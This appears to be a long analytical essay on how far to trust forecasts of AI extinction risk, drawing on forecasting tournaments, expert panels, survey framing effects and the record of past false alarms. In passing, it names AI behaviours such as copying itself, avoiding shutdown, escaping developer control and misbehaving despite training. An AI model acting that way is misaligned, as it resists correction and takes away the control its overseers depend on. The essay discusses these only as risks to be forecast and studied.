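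| Progress in AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

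If each percentage is the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one by the same date, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many such questions, since half of all results should exceed that forecaster's median. Both groups averaged well below 50%, and the superforecasters were lower. However, all four results depended on language models improving quickly over the same three years, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

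On the Olympiad question, the experts gave a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. That likelihood ratio is some evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI improves.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

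In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts may therefore have been more accurate on AI partly because they were confident in new technology generally, as well as because they knew how AI was developing.

The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on the 38 questions held different views about the long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so a reader can't settle the dispute over extinction by siding with the most accurate forecasters.

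Skill at forecasting may still be related to good judgement about extinction, because luck can hide a real correlation. Participants differed little in accuracy, so luck must have had a large effect on their scores. If it accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people.

### Fast progress and danger

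The superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they may not have underestimated its danger by as much. A forecast of extinction also depends on what advanced AI would try to do, whether it could kill everyone, and how well people would respond, and nobody has scored the forecasters on any of these.

In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Their answers give some idea of how much the speed of progress matters.

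| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, in the tournament | 0.225% | 2% |
| If such AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The first row differs from the earlier table because it includes only people who answered the later survey. When superforecasters assumed early arrival, their estimate more than quadrupled to 1%, so their views on timing affected their views on danger. But 1% was still half of what the AI experts estimated without that assumption. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it, so most of the disagreement is about something other than timing. These ratios are rough because only 23 AI experts answered the question and the later survey did not define extinction in detail.

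The accuracy results also weaken an argument for siding with the superforecasters. In 2023 *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* preferred their estimates of biological catastrophe to those of domain experts, partly because of their track record, though it described the evidence for that record as scant. Some of the evidence came from forecasts of the results of economic development programmes, where superforecasters were better than academics at giving a range likely to contain the result. Two years later, neither group was clearly more accurate on the 38 questions.

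### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again to find out why people disagree about AI risk. It brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for a project it later described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned participants were domain experts recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours.

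The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% over the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited new attention to AI from politicians and the public as a reason, so not all of the small change came from the sceptics' arguments.

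Lack of effort does not explain this result well, and neither does misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's case. The researchers looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

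That seems very little for one of the best questions they could find, but there is a mathematical reason to expect small shifts. A person's forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts they would hold after each possible answer. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would cut their forecast to 6.2%, while the other would raise it to 29.7%:

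0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

The more likely answer changes their forecasts by less than five points. If both sides expected the answer to some question to bring their forecasts closer, they would already disagree less.

The sceptics were less complacent about AI than their 0.12% forecast suggests. They gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. They put the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, at 30%, compared with the concerned group's 40%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

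Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the danger comes this century. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Each side chose a reference class, and a benchmark result in 2030 could not easily refute either choice.

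The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. The break-ins of 2026 are roughly that kind of evidence, though Anthropic found no attempt to escape oversight in its own incidents.

### The expert panel

The tournament was held once, but in June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. The researchers chose people policymakers would be likely to consult.

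The panel has also tended to expect too little progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 on the hard section of a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, would be 14%. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model scored 33%, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test then had only 15 problems. The model solved five, and other leading models had already solved three between them.

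Another forecast was nearly overtaken before the survey had finished. In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. In 2025 the median expert had also given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.

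Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. In 2022 the superforecasters had predicted slower progress than the experts, so part of that disagreement has disappeared.

In the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. So superforecasters do not always give lower estimates of harm than experts. Their low estimates in the tournament were for disasters of unprecedented scale.

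For those larger disasters, the survey asked about two possible worlds. In one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the other, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
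|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely with rapid progress (10%) as with slow progress (2%). If they are right, their habit of underestimating progress also leads them to underestimate the risk. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and slow progress the remaining 80%, would put the overall risk at 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60% raises the risk to 6.8%. Nobody has checked the 10% and 2% estimates, which are judgements about danger rather than speed.

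General pessimism about technology is a poor explanation for the panel's answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert in the next survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July, expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow. Both surveys closed before the summer's break-ins became public.

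### How the question changes the answer

The institute's tests on the public showed that forecasts of very unlikely events can depend heavily on how the question is asked. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

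The follow-up differed in both its scale and its examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. People rarely use percentages below 1% in everyday life, so respondents may have said 2% to mean "very unlikely". But the examples included a 1-in-10-million chance, which could have pulled answers down. Giving the same examples with both kinds of scale would separate the two effects.

Percentages have another drawback near zero. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. One reason is that errors near the end of a scale have more room on one side. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1% can answer at most 0.1 percentage points too low, but many points too high. If nine people answer 0.1% and the tenth person carelessly answers 5%, the average is 0.59%, almost six times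 what most of them believe. The median, which the institute reports, stays at 0.1%, but it too will be too high if most people overestimate the risk.

The experts' 3% for extinction from AI could be just an effect of the percentage scale. When the results came out, the institute had not tried the odds version on its experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in these groups, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an expert who has only discussed the risk in percentages could have formed that view on the same faulty scale. The institute would need to run the test to find out.

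Differences between surveys can be just as confusing. The experts on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. Yet the 272 experts in the survey Axios reported gave a 20% chance within five years to outcomes that included harm that could kill millions. An event that kills millions also kills 50, so the answers would be inconsistent if the same people had given both and both were about actual deaths. But the surveys had different participants, and the second survey's wording includes AI gaining a dangerous capability that nobody then uses.

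The wording of one question led the institute itself to misread the answers. The first version of its panel report said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked how panellists would describe the progress when 2030 came. Someone who expects 23% of a panel to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that the majority will choose something else, which is very different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after a reader pointed out the problem.

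## The record of past warnings of disaster

Researchers have been scoring experts' forecasts for only a few decades. Critics of the warnings about AI more often cite a longer, less systematic record of eminent people who wrongly predicted the end of civilisation.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026) made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, ten days after Coxon's resignation. Between the world wars, he recalls, a British leader predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Later the American ambassador Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was heading for nuclear war and that he believed nothing could prevent it. The Cold War then ended with almost no fighting. In Mueller's view, the alarmists moved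 on to Japan, China and terrorism, and now to AI.

The argument runs:

1. Experts have often predicted that technology, or war fought with it, would bring catastrophe.
2. The catastrophes did not come.
3. So present warnings, including those about AI, deserve little weight.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, states the second premise in its strongest form by calling the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. That is false, because the chemists who warned about the ozone layer were right. Mueller needs only the weaker claim that most such warnings failed, but his conclusion still follows only if the failed warnings he lists are a fair sample and the warnings about AI resemble them.

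His first example is less of a failure than it looks. The British leader was Stanley Baldwin, speaking about aircraft in 1932, and Palladium prints more of the speech. Baldwin said another war would destroy European civilisation, and air power would do more than any other force to destroy it. The war came within seven years, bombers burned whole cities, and about 7% of Europe's people died. Baldwin was right about the war and the bombers but wrong about how bad the result would be. His exaggeration probably did harm, because fear of the bomber made British leaders more reluctant to confront Hitler. But anyone who gave the speech little weight in 1932 would have been badly prepared for the bombing of 1940.

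### Four warnings with dates

Many of Mueller's examples have no deadline, so it is hard to say when they failed. Four later warnings are easier to check.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes anyone started. Famines in that decade killed many people, including in Bangladesh and Cambodia, but nowhere near that number. The world's population has grown from about 4 billion in the early 1970s to 8 billion now, and there is far more food. New varieties of wheat and rice account for much of the increase in food. The forecast was still mistaken, because plant breeders had begun developing these varieties long before the book appeared and Ehrlich had said that no such effort could succeed in time. He specialised in butterflies, and an agronomist would have known more about what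 the new wheat could do.

**Nuclear and other attacks.** In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 national security experts. The 85 who replied included former defence secretaries and a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reported a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The experts put the chance of a "dirty bomb" spreading radioactive material over much of a city at 40%. Lugar thought the answers implied a chance of up to 70% of at least one attack with nuclear, biological, chemical or radioactive weapons.

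In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) re-examined the survey and found that none of these attacks had happened. A sarin attack near Damascus in 2013 killed hundreds of people, but the survey asked about chemical attacks by terrorists, and most governments that investigated blamed the Syrian state.

This is only moderate evidence against the experts. Their ten-year medians were 20% for a nuclear attack, 20% for a biological one, 15% for a chemical one and 40% for a dirty bomb. If the four risks were independent, the chance of a quiet decade was:

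0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 33%

A rival forecaster who gave each kind of attack a 2% chance would have put the chance of a decade without any at 92%. The quiet decade therefore cuts the odds favoring the experts' view over the rival's to about a third of their earlier value. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, joked four years after the survey that 2010 would have to be very gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. But even the highest of those estimates, 25% for a dirty bomb, left a 75% chance of no such attack.

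The experts did worse when they had to give a number. Of the 63 who estimated how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 20 years, 46 said between four and ten, and only three said fewer than two. By 2025 the only new nuclear state was North Korea, which held its first test in 2006.

It is hard to tell whether action averted the attacks. The experts already knew about the programme that Lugar and Senator Sam Nunn had started in 1991 to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, so their estimates should have allowed for it. Later measures may have stopped an attack, but a decade without one doesn't prove that they did. Lugar also chose the experts himself, to draw attention to the problem, and nearly four-fifths of them wanted their country to spend more on it. He warned readers that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing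 it omitted the warning.

In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that there would be a biological disaster. Under the terms given in the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*, bioterror or "bioerror" had to cause a million casualties in a single event within six months, starting no later than the end of 2020. Ostertag quotes the bet's definitions, under which bioerror meant an accident with the same effect as a terror attack, and casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment.

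Covid-19 then killed more than a million people by the autumn of 2020. Rees's bet was still unsettled after its deadline, UnHerd reported, because the outcome depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or came from an animal. In the *New Statesman* article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, Rees (2021) returned to the question of who won. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to pay but thought that would be the wrong result. Rees correctly predicted the disaster's size and date, which mattered more for public health than whether its cause met the terms of a $400 bet.

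The millennium bug arose because programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. The consultant Peter de Jager publicised the problem in 1993, and a few years later the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only scattered faults occurred at the new year. One fault gave more than 150 pregnant women in England wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

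De Jager's warning was sound, because programmers found real faults and fixed them. Yardeni's forecast of a recession is more doubtful, because countries such as Italy, which started late and spent less, also had few problems. They may have benefited from repairs made elsewhere, since much of the world's software came from the same suppliers, but their experience suggests that he overestimated the danger.

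### Choosing the examples

Four cases are too few to estimate how often such warnings prove correct, and choosing four others could give a different result. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticized arguing from selected cases in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to the argument that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

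Alexander points out that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. An example is useful evidence only if the person offering it did not choose it for its outcome. Anyone using past panics as a guide would have to show that they are more common than dangers people ignored, and he doubts that anyone has. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake, and that he once liked an argument that superintelligence might be possible because Rutherford had been wrong about atomic power.

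*Warnings*, by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, has the same fault. It describes experts who foresaw disasters and were ignored, including one who predicted the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2018), who picks stocks for a living, replied that thousands of equally competent people are always warning that some company is in trouble.

The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* cover cases including asbestos, benzene and lead in petrol (Collaborative on Health and the Environment, 2013). According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each case's author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did. In most of the cases, a warning was right and nobody acted on it, so they show that ignoring experts can do great harm, but not how often experts are right. While preparing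 the first volume, the editors invited industry to send in examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable.

### Counting true and false alarms

In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched books, articles and websites for claims that a government had regulated a danger that was not real. They found 88, many from a few books critical of regulation, and checked each against later scientific reviews.

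| What they concluded | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | mobile phones |
| An alarm, but no regulation | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | saccharin |

Critics had offered these cases as false alarms, yet nearly a third were real dangers. But Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms depends heavily on their definition. They counted a warning as a false alarm only if it led to regulation and scientists were at least 67% confident that the danger was absent. This excludes the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, although large studies found no link and the scare led British parents to refuse the vaccine. Someone asking whether to believe warnings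 would still count that claim as a false alarm.

If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the total would be 15 false alarms against 28 real risks. The number of false alarms is probably lower, because one of the 11 was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. A risk classed as real could also be much smaller than originally warned. Hansen and Tickner classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, though most American forests showed no known harm. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers, but they did not count both in one sample of warnings.

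An older collection comes closer to doing that. For *Technology and Social Shock* (1977), Edward Lawless and his team listed more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the American public. They studied 45 in detail, trying to choose a representative set but following no strict rule. About 30 years later, the sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 of the cases, all about health, and judged each against what scientists had since learned. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to Resources' review of his book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

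That makes 58% valid, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 75%. The judgements are also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur's book as calling mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate false alarms, but they class both as real risks.

Mazur looked for signs that could have separated true warnings from false ones at the time. Warnings more often proved valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more likely to be valid when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. The warnings of September 2026 do not look especially likely to be valid by these signs, since they began with posts on social media in a year crowded with alarming news about AI. But the signs come from only 31 cases,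 and the warning about the pesticide DDT had a similar start, since Rachel Carson was writing as a journalist soon after two other chemical scares.

A newspaper reader who gave all these health warnings little weight would have been wrong more often than right. The collections are much weaker evidence about forecasts of mass death, because most of the alarms were about a chemical, drug or device that might make some people ill. A researcher who can show that a substance causes cancer may have no skill at estimating the chance that a technology will kill a billion people.

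### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. This weakens his argument, because people seldom restrain something unless someone has convinced them it is dangerous, so warnings may have prevented some of the disasters on his list. Booker and colleagues mention the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the arms control agreements that followed it, as responses to the fear that nuclear deterrence might fail.

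The claim that a disaster didn't happen because people acted on the warning could excuse any failed prophecy, however foolish. Evidence that people acted doesn't show that they prevented the disaster, because it might never have happened. It helps to look at what happened in places or to people that the action did not reach.

The swine flu scare of 1976 was a false alarm by this test. That January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One of the soldiers died. Scientists believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two theories of influenza cycles also suggested that one was due. The experts who met President Gerald Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country.

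Only about 40 million of some 200 million Americans were vaccinated, and no epidemic followed among the rest or anywhere else in the world, so vaccination can't explain why there was none. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, and six of these patients had died. The disorder was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and another $83 million on compensation.

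Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible, given how many people a repeat of 1918 could have killed. A small probability of millions of deaths can justify a vaccine, as Price would argue. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, and the committee never openly discussed his idea. The main objection was that distributing the vaccine after an outbreak began would take too long.

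There is no control group for nuclear war, since everyone lived under the same deterrence and treaties. The long peace between the great powers fits both Mueller's view that the danger was small and the view that it was large but frightened leaders reduced it. Morgenthau was wrong in either case, because he said nuclear war could not be prevented.

### Which past warnings resemble this one

The base rate for warnings about AI depends on the reference class. More than half of the health scares in the American press were valid. Several predictions that many people would die came true, such as those Alexander mentions about the Second World War and AIDS. No prediction that technology would end civilisation has come true.

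The last class looks closest to a forecast of extinction, but it contains few independent cases. Palladium's history can be divided into about six: industrial war, nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource exhaustion from industrial growth, and global warming. If each had carried a 10% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving all six would have been 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%. At 90% each, it would have been one in a million. The record is therefore very strong evidence against predictions as confident as Morgenthau's, but almost no evidence against an estimate of 10% each time.

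The risks may not have been independent, and global warming is still under way. The six also include only fears that became popular. Palladium names others that stayed obscure, such as engineered pandemics and self-replicating machines, and including them would make the record of survival longer. But a long list of scenarios that few specialists thought likely would provide little evidence about those that many now take seriously.

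Ben Landau-Taylor's article in Palladium has a better argument than the count. He thinks modern societies have wanted stories of technological doom since the First World War. In his account, intellectuals show that some catastrophe is possible in principle, and then they or their popularisers claim that it is coming soon. If that happens whether or not a technology is dangerous, the likelihood ratio of such warnings is close to 1, as it would be if they were marketing. Mueller's argument is then at most a reason to ignore the warnings. Landau-Taylor recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits, and he accepts that the power to destroy has grown since 1918.

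Mueller's list leaves out past reassurances, some of which were wrong. For example, in the essay where he complained about the record of technology forecasting, Howard also assured readers that no one was trying to build a universal AI, though DeepMind's founders had set up their company in 2010 to do exactly that.

### When nobody survives to keep the record

Believers in extinction risk sometimes answer that a list of past warnings could never include a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the record the *anthropic shadow*. They argued that estimates of the rate of the worst disasters based on the Earth's history will tend to be too low, because observers can exist only on a planet where no such disaster has happened recently. Tegmark and Bostrom had found the same gap in the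 safety case for the American collider.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that these unobservable histories bias the estimate. An older thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie helps show why someone might agree with him. Fifty marksmen fire at a condemned man and all miss. He could not have observed anything else, since he would be dead if they had hit him, but his survival still gives him good reason to think they meant to miss.

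If 1,000 planets enter a century with a 50% chance of extinction and another 1,000 enter it with no chance, about 500 of the dangerous planets and all 1,000 of the safe ones will still have people on them at the end. The shadow argument is right that all the survivors will see an unbroken record of survival. But only about a third of the inhabited planets will be dangerous ones, down from half at the start. A survivor who began at even odds should now think their planet twice as likely to have been safe as dangerous.

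Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence counts as evidence in this way, and the dispute is harder to settle for disasters that happened before there were any people. It matters less for warnings made in living memory. Like the condemned man, someone who feared nuclear war in 1960 and is still alive in 2026 can treat their survival as some evidence about how great the danger was.

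The anthropic shadow also applies only to disasters that leave no observers. Ehrlich's famine, Lugar's attacks, a third world war and most of the other disasters Mueller lists would have left people to record them, so their absence from history is ordinary evidence against the predictions. Defenders of a high estimate of AI risk can't use the shadow to explain why those predictions failed.

### Ninety percent right

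Mueller thinks today's alarmists are more careful than Morgenthau. He writes that if people are still here in ten years, those who gave extinction a 10% chance will be free to boast that they were "90 percent right". He is correct that one decade without a catastrophe can't refute a 10% forecast, but a long series of such forecasts can be refuted if far fewer than 10% come true.

Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance and a rival gives it 0.1%. The first therefore gives a 90% chance of no disaster, and the second 99.9%. If no disaster happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.90, so the odds that the first forecaster is right rather than the rival fall by about a tenth. Each further independent forecast that ends the same way multiplies the odds by about 0.90 again. The last column below is for a reader who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right.

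| Independent forecasts, no disaster | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the 10% forecaster is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 44 | 0.01 | 1% |

A single disaster would move the odds the other way by a factor of 100, since 10% is a hundred times 0.1%. It would take about 44 cases without a disaster to cancel that change.

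In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told a congressional hearing that he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though he said it could be 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) noted that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and suggested a figure about ten times lower. If the risk were 20% every year, the chance of 19 years without such an explosion would be about 1.4%; at 2% a year, it would be 68%. That record would cut the odds of the higher rate, relative to the lower one, to about a fiftieth of what they were. Garwin gave an estimate for only one year, so it would be unfair to score him as if he had made 19 forecasts, but the record is strong evidence against still holding his view in 2026.

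Twenty independent forecasts are hard to collect for AI. If 20 researchers each give extinction by 2036 a 10% chance, they are all forecasting the same event, so a decade without extinction counts as only one test. Dividing the decade into years doesn't help, since the ten years together still produce a ratio of about 0.90. If the forecaster expects most of the danger late in the decade, the early years provide almost no test of the forecast.

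A usable record would require forecasters to also put numbers on smaller, more frequent events, such as an AI system copying itself outside its developer's control or an attack that shuts down a hospital. Lugar's experts did something similar. They gave separate figures for four kinds of attack and for the number of new nuclear states, so their forecasts can now be checked. They were too pessimistic about the number of new nuclear states and probably about the attacks.

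## How to weigh expert forecasts against other evidence

Others could check the numbers from Lugar's experts years later, but nobody can yet check Hubinger's 10%. To decide how far to move their own estimate towards his, readers have to consider what Hubinger is in a position to know, what might bias him, and what other evidence there is.

### What an expert is in a position to know

In September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC that anyone who didn't listen to the warnings of AI's own experts would have to be a "moron". Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, replied that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. He pointed out that even Nobel laureates stray outside their fields. Geoffrey Hinton makes claims about AI and consciousness that exasperate cognitive scientists, and Demis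 Hassabis of Google DeepMind has astonished drug developers by forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might kill everyone, he cited the attack on Hugging Face. Ball says he could have made up that story without inside knowledge.

Ball reported in his later article that the linguist Emily Bender objects to how news coverage has "constructed" expertise about AI. In May she had told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

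Two overconfident laureates don't show that insiders forecast worse than other people, and in the 2022 tournament AI specialists were less wrong about AI progress than superforecasters were. Marcus accepts that Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, can testify to what people there believe, but sees less reason to think that such people understand how the world works outside their technical field. Marcus says that those who predict a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about war.

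The same rule applies to the critics. Bender studies language and Marcus studies the mind, which gives neither of them special authority on whether a society could survive an attack by machines. Part of the forecast does fall within the insiders' field. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's expertise applies to whether developers can keep control of their systems, but much less clearly to whether losing control would kill everyone.

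In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (1996), software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini listed three conditions for trusting an engineer's intuition: the engineer has seen many similar cases, has learned how they turned out, and had information at the time that was relevant to the outcome. Someone who says new software will fail less than once in a billion hours would need to have watched many similar products perform that well, and nobody has. But plenty of engineers have watched projects fall short of their targets. Strigini therefore thinks it more reasonable to trust an expert who says a system will not be as safe as required than one who says it will.

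People in Hubinger's job have often watched models misbehave despite their training, which supports his claim that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but not his estimate of the probability of extinction. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complains that journalists hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event.

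A reader can also judge the arguments without relying on anyone's authority. Gowers describes the debate as layers, with the objections that occur to people first at the bottom, the usual replies above them, and so on. He admits that until recently his own doubts came from the bottom layer, including the objection that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. Anyone can check whether a sceptic has answered the standard reply to an objection like this. But people can build many layers of argument on a false assumption, so this method is better for spotting weak objections than for finding out who is right.

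### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to reassure

Some critics see a commercial motive for predicting catastrophe. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also looks worth an enormous investment. Serazio (2026) makes a similar case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Marcus says that investors put in billions more each time someone predicts doom.

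But companies can profit from a sincere warning. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the latest warnings came as AI companies were about to sell shares, but also that such fears helped motivate many of those companies' founders. The founders can't have adopted the fear to promote a share sale many years later, though the sale might affect when and how loudly their companies express it.

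Self-selection is harder to rule out. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. They add that in AI safety circles, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment.

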